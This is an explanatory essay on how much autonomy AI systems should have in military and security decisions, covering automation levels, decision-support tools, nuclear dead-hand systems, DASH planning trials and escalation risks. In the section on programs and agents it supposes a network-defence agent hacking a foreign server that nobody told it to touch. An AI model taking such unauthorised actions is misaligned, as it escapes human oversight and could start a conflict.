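# Limits on the autonomy of AI systems that make strategic decisions in security

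## What does it mean for an AI system to make a strategic decision alone?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the software and machinery that armed forces, intelligence services and cyber defenders use for work that once needed human perception or judgement. It finds vehicles in satellite pictures, ranks targets, steers drones, plans supplies and shoots down rockets. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) estimates that worldwide spending on military AI was $4.6 billion in 2022 and $9.2 billion in 2023, and forecasts $38.8 billion for 2028.

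Autonomy is the extent to which a system can choose and act without a person's approval at the time. Many AI systems in security help people make decisions, while some already act on their own. Navies have used guns with considerable autonomy to protect their ships since the 1980s. Deciding how much autonomy to allow is harder when a system's choice could start, widen or end a war.

### Tactical acts, strategic effects

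The US armed forces sort military decisions into three levels. At the strategic level, as Small Wars Journal (2025) summarises the doctrine, national leaders decide whether to go to war, which alliances to form and what the fighting is meant to achieve. At the tactical level, soldiers and crews decide how to fight a particular engagement, such as what to fire at and when to pull back. At the operational level, between these two, commanders arrange battles and movements into a campaign that serves the leaders' aims.

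This scheme classifies decisions largely by the rank of whoever makes them, so it is a poor guide to decisions made by machines. For example, a patrol ship in a strait that two states claim might fire on an approaching vessel because its crew, or its software, predicted an attack. The decision is tactical by any ordinary standard, since it concerns one target and a few minutes. But if the vessel belonged to the other state's navy and sailors died, that state's government would have to decide whether to respond, and its allies would have to decide whether to back it. The two states could be in a conflict within hours without either cabinet having discussed it.

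In the foreword to Finney's *On Strategy* (2020), a US Army primer, the strategy scholar Colin Gray argues that every use of a weapon is tactical and that only its consequences are strategic. In his view, soldiers do politics, strategy and tactics all at once, whether they know it or not. *Politics, Strategy and Tactics*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, argues that the distinctions between these levels have become blurred and needlessly complex.

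Gray's test is hard to use in practice because it depends on an act's consequences, which come after the act, while limits on a machine have to be set beforehand. A workable definition therefore depends on what an act could bring about. A strategic decision is a choice that can change whether a state is in conflict, with whom, or how intensely. By that definition, the shot in the disputed strait is strategic, but the same shot by the same system in the third year of an open naval war probably isn't, because one more engagement changes little. The usual worry is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, though a choice that ends a war is just as strategic.

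### The steps of a decision

Even a fast decision has several steps. On the patrol ship, radar and cameras pick up an object (sensing). Someone or something concludes that it is a hostile vessel on an attack run (interpreting). Possible responses are then listed: hail it, fire a warning shot, or fire to sink it (proposing). One is selected (choosing), and the gun turns and fires (acting). A machine can do any of these steps and leave the rest to people.

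*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how operators and computers should divide the work of remotely controlling the sensors and mechanical arms of undersea vehicles. It includes a ten-level scale of automation that people still cite. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in 2000, roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
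|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
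| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person |

A single number hides a lot, however. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and each of these can sit at its own level of automation. (Their "selecting an action" takes in both proposing and choosing. The two are worth keeping apart here, because a great deal of military software proposes and leaves the choosing to an officer.)

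A system can have different levels of autonomy at different steps, as with a sentry robot that South Korea installed for testing along its northern border in 2010. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) reports that the robot's heat and motion sensors detect a person two miles away in daylight and alert a command centre, where soldiers can speak to the person through the robot and decide whether it fires. It also cites an engineering journal's report that the robot has an automatic mode in which it can make that decision itself. If so, changing one setting moves the decision from a soldier to the robot without changing any other step.

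### In, on and out of the loop

Most public argument about autonomy concerns the choosing step and uses the shorthand of a human in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can only intervene while the machine acts by itself, and a person out of the loop can do neither. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), by the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes the first two by whether the machine stops until a person does something or carries on without waiting. On the ten-level scale, levels 1 to 5 keep a person in the loop and level 6 puts a person on it. From level 7 upwards, people can learn of an action only after it is complete.

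War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* separates three ideas that people conflate under the word "autonomy": the relationship of command between person and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it makes. These vary independently, so a machine doesn't have to be clever to act without human control. A land mine is one of the simplest weapons, yet once soldiers have laid it, nobody approves or supervises its detonation.

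The labels can also make a system seem to be under more human control than it is. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, nominally keeps a person in the loop, but as Human Rights Watch described it in 2012, the operator receives a recommended response a split second after detection and must order the launch almost at once. The American C-RAM, a land-based gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, allows even less time. Human Rights Watch quotes the military writer P. W. Singer, who put the time for overriding it at half a second and added that few operators are willing to challenge the machine. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous when human supervision is too limited to make a difference. That seems right, but it makes full autonomy a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much time and information an operator needs to supervise a weapon effectively.

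### Authority and influence

Lawrence Freedman's preface to Finney's volume reserves the title of strategist for the person who decides what happens, when and to what end. Everyone else is an adviser and does not answer for the result. Formal authority is easy to identify because it belongs to the person whose approval the action needs. Influence is harder to see, and software can have a lot of it without having any authority.

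Decision-support systems analyse or recommend while a person formally decides. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes how one might work in targeting. The system combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by people living nearby to produce a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is preparing to move, and asks for new options that use only the forces already in place. The system offers one, warns that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and revises its estimate of civilian harm. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to bystanders.

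People make every choice in this story, but nearly everything they weigh came from the system, including which targets they saw and how many bystanders they thought were there. If the revised estimate is half what it should be, the officers can deliberate carefully and still approve a strike that they would have refused on the true figure. The system's recommendation has then settled the outcome, even though the officers still had the authority to decide. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call it a flawed presumption that such systems preserve human judgement merely because they don't pull the trigger.

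Staff officers and intelligence agencies have always framed choices for their superiors, and a leader who relies on a bad briefing has still made the decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that AI differs in pace and scale, because it produces recommendations faster than people under time pressure can verify them. Unless a person could have learned from another source, in time to act, that the machine was wrong, their approval adds little beyond making someone responsible. Experiments can measure how often people do check and how much automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it) interferes.

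AI systems can also influence strategic decisions indirectly. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points to image-recognition and text-writing tools that have no formal connection with nuclear weapons. Their output can feed into an intelligence assessment, then a larger one, and finally advice to a head of state who does not know that AI was involved.

### Programs, language models and agents

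The kind of machine making the decision also matters. The defensive guns and interceptors described above mostly run fixed programs, which fire when a condition is met. Human Rights Watch classes them as "automatic", using a distinction from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. An automatic robot repeats a set sequence in an orderly setting, like an arm painting cars, while an autonomous one works in open surroundings and adjusts to what its sensors detect. With a fixed program, engineers and officers have made the decision in advance by writing the condition (an object this fast, this close, on this course). The machine can misjudge whether the condition is met, but it can't produce a response that nobody programmed.

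A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT, is an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text and that answers, reasons and plans in words. Mishra and colleagues trace these models to a 2017 Google paper on a design called the transformer, which let developers build one general-purpose model instead of a separate one for each task. The same model can summarise intercepted messages and play the enemy in a war game. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China have used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Because developers don't write a rule for each answer, no one can look up in advance how a model will respond.

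A language model by itself produces only text, whereas an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software or machines. Many current agents are language models with tools attached. The model gets a goal, picks a step such as searching a log or running a command, reads the result and picks the next step, until it judges the goal met or somebody stops it. In network defence, a fixed program with the rule "if this file appears, disconnect the computer" can only do that or do nothing. An agent with the goal "keep intruders off this network" might disconnect the computer, reset passwords, trace the intruder to a server in another country and, if its permissions allow, break into that server. That last step, which nobody wrote into the agent's instructions, could be a strategic decision.

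Both arrangements delegate, giving a system or a subordinate the authority to decide within stated limits. A fixed program's limits leave it almost no choice. An agent has to make more of the decision itself, so far more depends on its guardrails, the technical, procedural or legal limits on what it may do alone. Shanahan expects that with advanced AI, enforcing what an agent must not do will be much harder than giving it a task.

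An AI system makes a strategic decision alone when it chooses an act that can change whether, with whom or how intensely a state is in conflict, and no person has to approve the act at the time. The system still decides alone if its supervisor has neither the time nor the information to step in. It doesn't need to be sophisticated, so a few lines of code that launched a missile whenever a sensor tripped would qualify.

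### Four test decisions

Four decisions make useful test cases because they differ widely in speed, in what the decider has to know, and in their consequences.

Shooting down an incoming missile takes seconds. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which first went to sea in 1980, can autonomously search for approaching missiles and aircraft, judge whether they are a threat, track them, fire at 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute and check whether it has destroyed the target. The decision to fire depends on whether the object on the radar is a weapon heading for the ship. The target is usually a munition with nobody aboard, though the gun can also fire at aircraft.

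Cutting an infected computer off from a network is nearly as fast, and the defender is acting on its own equipment. Security software watches for signs of an intruder, such as an unfamiliar program or many files suddenly being encrypted. When the signs are strong enough, the software or a person at a security desk blocks the computer's connections, often leaving one channel open so that staff can examine it. Speed matters because some malicious software can copy itself to other machines within minutes. Staff can reconnect the computer later, but until then they lose whatever it was used for, which could be one clerk's email or the display at an air-defence post.

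Retaliating for a cyberattack requires judging who did it and how to respond. To identify the attacker, investigators compare the malicious code, the servers it contacted and any relevant intelligence with records of earlier operations. They often reach some degree of confidence but have no proof, because attackers route their traffic through third countries and sometimes plant another group's tools. Leaders may then do nothing, or choose a response ranging from a public accusation or sanctions to a cyber operation or military force. The process may take days or many months, and software could take part in either judgement.

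In the United States, the president decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders order or withhold their use. Shanahan lists its functions under US doctrine as managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces to carry it out. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of the systems involved. In some crises leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate. Under launch-on-warning, where a state fires on the basis of its sensors before the enemy's warheads land, they might have only a few minutes to rule out a false alarm and decide. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into these systems or into the formal decision procedure, but thought it almost certain that AI would enter the neighbouring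 systems that feed them.

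## What do states gain by letting machines decide?

The usual reasons for autonomy are that, in some situations, a person answers too late, is out of contact, or chooses worse than a machine would. Stassis (2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*, reports that Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, said bluntly that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the AI should do it. A less obvious reason is that an opponent may take a threat more seriously if no person can call it off.

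Rivalry gives states another reason to automate. Autonomous systems don't tire, and Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that once one side automates its forces, the other may have little choice but to match it. A state's main gain from autonomy can therefore be avoiding a loss, and two rivals can both end up with more autonomy than either wanted.

### Seconds to react

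A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is close. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres only once it is within about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 90 seconds. A supersonic missile at 900 metres a second takes about 30. In that time the ship's crew has to notice the track, rule out a friendly aircraft, choose a weapon and fire, preferably with enough time left to fire again after a miss.

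The last layer of defence has much less time. A gun with an effective range of 1.5 kilometres has 5 seconds to destroy the slower missile and under 2 seconds to destroy the faster one. If an officer takes 3 seconds to read the display and press a button, waiting for approval uses up more than half of the time available against the slower missile and all of it against the faster one. Several missiles arriving together would need several approvals at once.

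This is the best case for letting a machine decide alone, because the officer would be looking at the same radar track as the computer, with no time to consult anything else. People still make an important decision earlier, when they judge that the surrounding sea and air are dangerous enough to switch the gun to automatic.

Malicious software can move just as fast. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer attacked database servers across the internet. The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and within ten minutes the worm had reached most of the servers it could infect. At that initial rate, each minute of delay multiplies the infections by more than 100 until few targets remain. An analyst who opens the alert after five minutes can do little more than assess the damage. Careful break-ins are speeding up too, because intruders can now use AI agents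 to explore a network and try stolen passwords without waiting for a person at each step.

At that speed, automatic disconnection is worth the occasional mistake, which staff can undo. The argument doesn't extend to retaliation, because attacking a server in another country rarely stops a worm that is already spreading at home, and the state can still retaliate next week.

### When the link fails

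In Ukraine both armies steer small attack drones by radio, and each jams the other's signals. The link is weakest near the target, because the defender places its jammers there and the drone flies too low for a clear line to its operator. The operator may fly the drone for ten minutes and then lose the video in the last few seconds.

Developers responded with software for the final approach. The operator selects a vehicle on the video screen, and a small computer on the drone tracks that image and steers towards it, so the drone can still hit its target after losing contact with the operator. This delegates very little, because a person has already picked the target. A drone that loses contact soon after take-off is a harder problem, since nobody can select a target for it. It has to turn back, crash or search for a target by itself, and the last option moves the choice of target from a person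 to software.

Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. The cable adds weight and limits where the drone can go, but it keeps a person in the loop. The case for autonomy as an answer to jamming therefore depends on how good the alternatives are, and it is strongest for aircraft and submarines that travel too far for any cable.

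### More data than staff can read

Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted messages produce far more material than analysts can examine, and most of it is useless. Software such as the Maven targeting system, used by the US armed forces, can sort through it without the boredom that human analysts face. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the US Air Force's special operations command, credited an AI tool with saving many aircraft in the war with Iran. This is his judgement and not a measurement, but commanders are well placed to know which tools their crews rely on.

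When machines only sort material, people still make the decision. States face pressure to delegate more when people can't keep up with the sorted material either. Trials of planning software give the best public figures comparing machines and people at that point.

### Machine-made battle plans

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software companies build planning tools and military staff work through simulated battles. Most of the staff are battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Their plans, called courses of action, set out which aircraft, weapons and sensors to send against a target, by which route and when.

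After the first experiment, in the summer of 2025, Breaking Defense reported that the tools had doubled the number of problems staff could address and tripled the number of valid solutions. The Air Force said the machines' error rate was about the same as that of humans.

The second experiment produced less favourable results for AI. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general on the programme as saying that staff made three plans in about 16 minutes while AI tools made ten in roughly 8 seconds, but that some of the AI plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as leaving out the right sensor for the weather. The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, said the software was about as accurate as humans in the same experiment, and that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised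 the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

Subtle mistakes matter because somebody has to find them. Suppose three of ten plans are bad and an officer needs two minutes to check each of the ten. Checking them all takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three plans of their own. The officer can stop at the first good plan or skip the checking, but the 8-second figure is still a poor measure of how soon a commander has a plan that works.

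In the third experiment, in September 2025, the machines outperformed human staff on quality as well as speed. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, says the tools produced plans in under a minute and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. Staff from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

That gap is partly due to how the experiment was set up. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but some of the tasks involved a drifting navy ship or a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both the people and the machines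 got about 20 pages of background beforehand, and the people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the text so that its software could use them.

The 97% also comes from the best of several tools, while the 48% describes the staff in general. A commander who bought one of the other tools would probably have got worse results. Still, tired and inexperienced people face unfamiliar problems in real wars, so the conditions weren't absurd. The result is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat such people at drafting plans from clean data.

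That result doesn't show that the tool could run the battle. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process. A later experiment, in May 2026, linked tools for three of these steps, including one that identified objects and one that matched them with available forces. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026), an officer says the team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. The Air Force was still analysing the data, so the officer's figure came without an error rate. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a further trial, reported in September, in which researchers measured the workload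 of a mixed Air Force and Space Force crew.

This evidence supports letting machines propose plans more strongly than letting them choose, because people picked the plans and the plans were tactical rather than strategic.

### Threats that nobody can call off

Commitment means binding oneself in advance to an action so that others believe it will follow. It matters most for nuclear threats, which are hard to believe because carrying them out would be terrible. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives two reasons why such threats usually fail to influence an opponent. Carrying out the threat would be irrational if the opponent can retaliate with its own nuclear weapons, and a strong international norm opposes nuclear use even against a state without them.

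The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a way round the first problem. A leader who would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still create a risk that one starts, and the opponent has to take that risk into account. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can prevent a crash by swerving.

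Giving a computer the authority to launch nuclear weapons is like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, because it limits a state's ability to back down. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) argues that a computer does not take into account whether using nuclear weapons would be irrational or ruinous unless its programmers make it do so. Other ways of raising the risk, such as putting missiles on high alert, still leave the decision to fire to a person.

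A little arithmetic makes the argument clearer. Suppose that one state demands something from another and threatens to attack if it refuses. Let *V* be what the disputed thing is worth to the target, *L* the target's loss if the attack comes, and *p* the chance, in the target's view, that refusal brings the attack. The target should yield when

*p* × *L* > *V*, or equivalently *p* > *V* / *L*.

In a hypothetical case, the stake is worth 10 to the target and an attack would mean a loss of 1,000. The threshold is therefore 10 / 1,000, or 1%. If the target believes there is a 0.5% chance that the other leader would attack, its expected loss from refusing is 5, less than the stake, so it refuses. If the leader then hands the decision to a machine and the target's estimate rises to 3%, the expected loss rises to 30. The target should now give way, even though it still believes the threat is 97%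 likely to be empty.

The threat also puts the threatener at risk. Suppose the threatener gains 10 if the target yields and loses 1,000 to retaliation if the machine fires. Suppose also that the 3% chance of the machine firing after a refusal is accurate, and that there is a further 0.5% chance of it firing by mistake whatever the target does. If the target is certain to yield, the threatener comes out ahead by 5 on average (a gain of 10, less 0.5% of 1,000). If there is a one-in-five chance that the target refuses, the average gain falls to 8, and the average losses are 5 from mistakes and 6 from refusals, leaving the threatener 3 worse off than if it had made no threat. With these numbers, the threatener benefits on average only if the chance of refusal is below one in eight.

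A target may refuse to give in to an automated threat because it cares more about the stake than the threatener realised, or because it doubts that the machine is on. It may also have a machine of its own, in which case neither side can back down and the two end up in conflict.

Mistaken launches also weaken the threat. The formula above assumes that a target that yields is safe. If there is a chance *q* that the machine fires anyway, yielding removes only part of the danger, and the target should compare (*p* − *q*) × *L* with *V*. With *p* at 3% and *q* at 2.5%, yielding saves an expected 5, which is again less than the stake of 10. A useful doomsday machine has to be dangerous if the target refuses but unlikely to fire if the target yields, unless yielding persuades the threatener to switch the machine off.

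The other difficulty is convincing the opponent that the leader has given up control. Everybody can see a steering wheel fly out of a car, but nobody outside a government can see whether its software has an off switch. A leader who claims to have given up control has a strong reason to keep some in secret, and the opponent knows this. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a demonstration, a public announcement or a private message could make the claim more convincing. They also argue that the target doesn't need to be certain, since it may give way if it thinks the machine could be on. In the invented case, too, a small rise in belief was enough.

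### Pre-delegation and Perimeter

States loosened central control over nuclear weapons long before modern AI. In 1957 President Eisenhower issued secret instructions that let some commanders use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if they could not reach him. This policy, called pre-delegation, was meant to ensure that an attack on Washington could not prevent retaliation.

Pre-delegation of nuclear authority spread control further than President Eisenhower's instructions might suggest. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific from Hawaii, lost contact with Washington for some part of every day. Under similar conditions, he passed the authority down to commanders whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with Hawaii. President Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place through the Cuban missile crisis. The political scientist Peter Feaver later told the US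 Senate that pre-delegation may frustrate an enemy's plans for a first strike but raises the risk that somebody uses a weapon without authority or in confusion.

Rules written in advance can also be badly wrong for the situation that arises. Until October 1968, a US plan provided for automatic full nuclear attacks on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack left the president dead or missing, even if that attack was conventional and regardless of who was behind it. President Johnson approved a change to a limited response against the appropriate country. The danger existed without computers, and programming a computer with the old plan would not have removed it.

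The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, because it feared losing its leaders. The system entered service in 1985. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked once somebody had activated it. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker.

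Accounts differ on that last step. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes a system that responds to a loss of contact by launching special missiles, which then transmit firing orders to the rest of the arsenal. It mentions no official. The difference matters because an official in the bunker could have refused. On the first account, Perimeter pre-delegated authority to a person, while on the second a machine made the final decision. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that the system still works and that Russia has improved it.

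The best argument for Perimeter is that it could make a leader less hasty. Soviet leaders who saw signs of an incoming attack had a strong reason to fire at once, before it killed them. If they trusted Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths, they could wait to see whether the warning was a false alarm. This benefit didn't require the enemy to know about Perimeter, which the Soviet Union kept secret. But an arrangement can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, so the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg found it paradoxical that American pre-delegation was secret too.

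### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, proposed that the United States might need an automated system of its own because warning times are shrinking. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, while a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes, a submarine's missile about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile perhaps six, according to an engineer they quote. They considered three other responses and found serious drawbacks in each. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike and still answer it, plan to strike first on strategic warning, or place its own missiles close enough to put rivals under the same time pressure and push them towards arms control.

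Under the design in their 2024 article, the president meets advisers soon after an election, works through a range of possible attacks and chooses a response to each. In manual mode, the system processes warning data faster and shows the president which of these responses best fits the attack. In automatic mode, which the president might switch on in a crisis and announce to the adversary, the system detects the attack, picks the response that fits it most closely and authorises that response. Several algorithms of different designs must agree on a warning before it goes forward, and people step in if the algorithms disagree.

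Their strongest point is that the existing system gives a president less than ten minutes to absorb the warning, hear the options and decide, while moving to safety and without ever having practised. A choice made calmly in peacetime could well be better. But manual mode, or taking part in exercises, would give the president that benefit without letting a machine launch anything.

In automatic mode, Lowther and McGiffin's design seems to give AI the authority to decide, though they say it does not. The president chooses the possible responses in advance, but the system determines whether an attack is happening, selects a response and starts it without anyone approving it at the time. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the original proposal as giving AI control of the launch button, which is roughly accurate.

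O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that the United States should not pursue a dead hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, even among scholars who see some benefit in nuclear automation, almost all find a substantial risk in removing people from launch decisions. Warning systems have given false alarms before, hackers might get in, and there is almost no data on nuclear war to train a machine on. Requiring several algorithms to agree helps only if they fail in different ways. Algorithms trained on the same simulations may all misread the same unusual signal.

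Another objection is that the United States can address this problem without letting a machine decide to launch. It keeps nuclear missiles on submarines that a surprise attack is unlikely to destroy, so it can still retaliate after the first six or ten minutes. Protecting communications and the line of succession would address the fear of losing the president. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are more confident that they could retaliate after a first strike. A weaker nuclear power that fears for its arsenal has more reason to build a dead hand, but it also has less money to test one.

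A government can end up with such a system without choosing it outright. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* warns of "creeping automation", in which small steps together undermine stability. Scharre and Depp (2026) return to that argument two years later in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, with AI more deeply built into military systems.

### An experiment on British MPs and the public

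Nobody has observed a state using an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys. Respondents read about a fictional crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

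In one version of the scenario, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, while in the other, Russia's AI will launch them automatically if its warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions say that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and the automated version adds that the system is on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether they would support such an attack.

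| | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both |
| Believed chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for attacking | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
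| Believed chance of a launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed an attack, against 10.9% of those who read the other version. Automation strengthened some people's opposition, but overall support for attacking was still between 42% and 47%. The study also tested the predictions that automation would make Russia seem more threatening and increase support for military spending, which would have been a disadvantage for Russia. It found no significant effect on either.

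In the first study, people were told that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second study omitted this statement because a real system might have an override. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to attack was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs' answers fit the theory less well. Automation was supposed to work by making the threat more believable. MPs didn't find the automated threat more believable, but they were still less willing to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have judged both threats equally likely to be carried out but felt less sure of that estimate for the machine, and so backed away from the worst outcome. Or they may have thought a machine would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down.

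The simple commitment formula also doesn't seem to explain the public's answers. In the first study, automation raised people's estimate of the chance of nuclear use after a NATO attack by 12.3 points, and their estimate of the chance of a mistaken launch without an attack by slightly more. At face value, holding back became no safer relative to attacking, yet people became more willing to hold back. They may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave in, or they may not have been weighing probabilities at all.

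A survey like this can't show how a cabinet would behave. Cabinet members would have days of argument, classified briefings and calls with allies, and they would bear the consequences. The scenario also removed the hardest part of making such a threat by having intelligence agencies vouch for the machine. Each MP read both versions and could have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The study covers only the target's side of one crisis, so it offers little evidence on whether a leader would accept the danger of switching the system on. It does support a narrower worry, that a leader who wanted to frighten a rival could find some reason to think automation would help.

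### Does command need another kind of reasoning?

All of these gains depend on a machine being able to make the decision competently. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that machines can't do this in military command, at either the tactical or the strategic level. They argue that machine learning is inductive, generalising from many past examples, while command needs abduction, which is reasoning from a few odd facts to the explanation that best accounts for them. They hold that induction can't replace abduction, and that more data or computing power won't change this.

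Suppose an enemy's radios go quiet, its bridging equipment leaves the depot and its hospitals start to empty. A good commander may conclude that a river crossing is coming, even if this enemy has never attempted one, but must also consider that the enemy may have staged these signs. Records of past battles contain few close matches, and an opponent who knows the records will avoid repeating them. The problem is worst for nuclear war, as Lowther and McGiffin admit in their 2019 article, because a machine can't learn it by playing millions of rounds, as it can with the board game Go.

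The objection is much weaker in late 2026 than it was in 2023. AI agents regularly find the cause of a fault in software they have never seen, by proposing an explanation, testing it and trying another if it fails. AI systems have also solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, which took new ideas as well as familiar patterns. Developers did train these systems on examples, but people learn from examples too, and how a system learned doesn't settle what kinds of reasoning it can do. The third DASH experiment adds small-scale evidence, since the best tool outperformed the staff on problems chosen to be unfamiliar.

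Part of the objection still holds, but for a different reason. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so developers can train a system on enormous numbers of attempts and reward the ones that work. They can't check a guess about an enemy government's intentions this way, because the answer may come months later or never, and the enemy is trying to mislead whoever is guessing. The DASH tools had a clean briefing that stated each weapon's probability of success, which removed much of the difficulty of command.

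Human commanders also lack that feedback. Most generals fight few wars, and many have badly misread their opponents. A fair test would give officers and machines the same incomplete and deliberately misleading evidence, which planning trials with tidy data don't do. Until someone runs that test, Hunter and Bowen's claim that machines can never command goes too far, but the successes in mathematics and software are not a good reason to trust a machine to judge an enemy's intentions.

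## How can machine decisions cause a war or disaster that nobody chose?

States usually escalate a conflict on purpose, because they hope to win something or fear losing more by holding back, but sometimes nobody intends it. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, calls escalation inadvertent when a state takes a step it considers harmless but its rival considers serious. Escalation can also be accidental, through an error or an unauthorised act, or catalytic, when a third party provokes two states into fighting. A single crisis can involve more than one of these.

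Machines can contribute to a war that nobody chose even when they work exactly as their designers intended. They can do so without authority over any weapon, by changing what leaders believe or how much time leaders have to think.

### Alarms about very rare events

A hypothetical warning system, far more reliable than any real one, detects 99% of nuclear attacks. On a day without an attack, its chance of a false alarm is 1 in 100,000, or about one false alarm every 274 years. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in a million, then when the alarm goes off, the chance that an attack is really under way is only about 9%.

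Counting days shows why. In 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. There would also be about 1,000 false alarms, so only 99 of the 1,099 alarms would be real. In general, if *p* is the daily chance of an attack, *d* the chance of detecting one and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, then

chance that an alarm is real = (*d* × *p*) / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

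Even a detector that caught every real attack would raise the chance that an alarm is real only from 9.0% to 9.1%, because false alarms can occur on any of the many days without an attack. A machine ordered to retaliate at every alarm would start about ten wars by mistake for each real attack it answered.

The answer depends heavily on *p*, which nobody can measure because no nuclear-armed state has ever attacked another with nuclear weapons. If leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000, the same alarm from the same system is 99% likely to be real. Whoever interprets the alarm therefore has to judge the political situation as well as the radar track. People are unreliable at this judgement too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (2021), Johnson notes that decision makers in a crisis tend to assume the worst and see what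 they expect to see. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States took seriously a false report that a Soviet attack was imminent.

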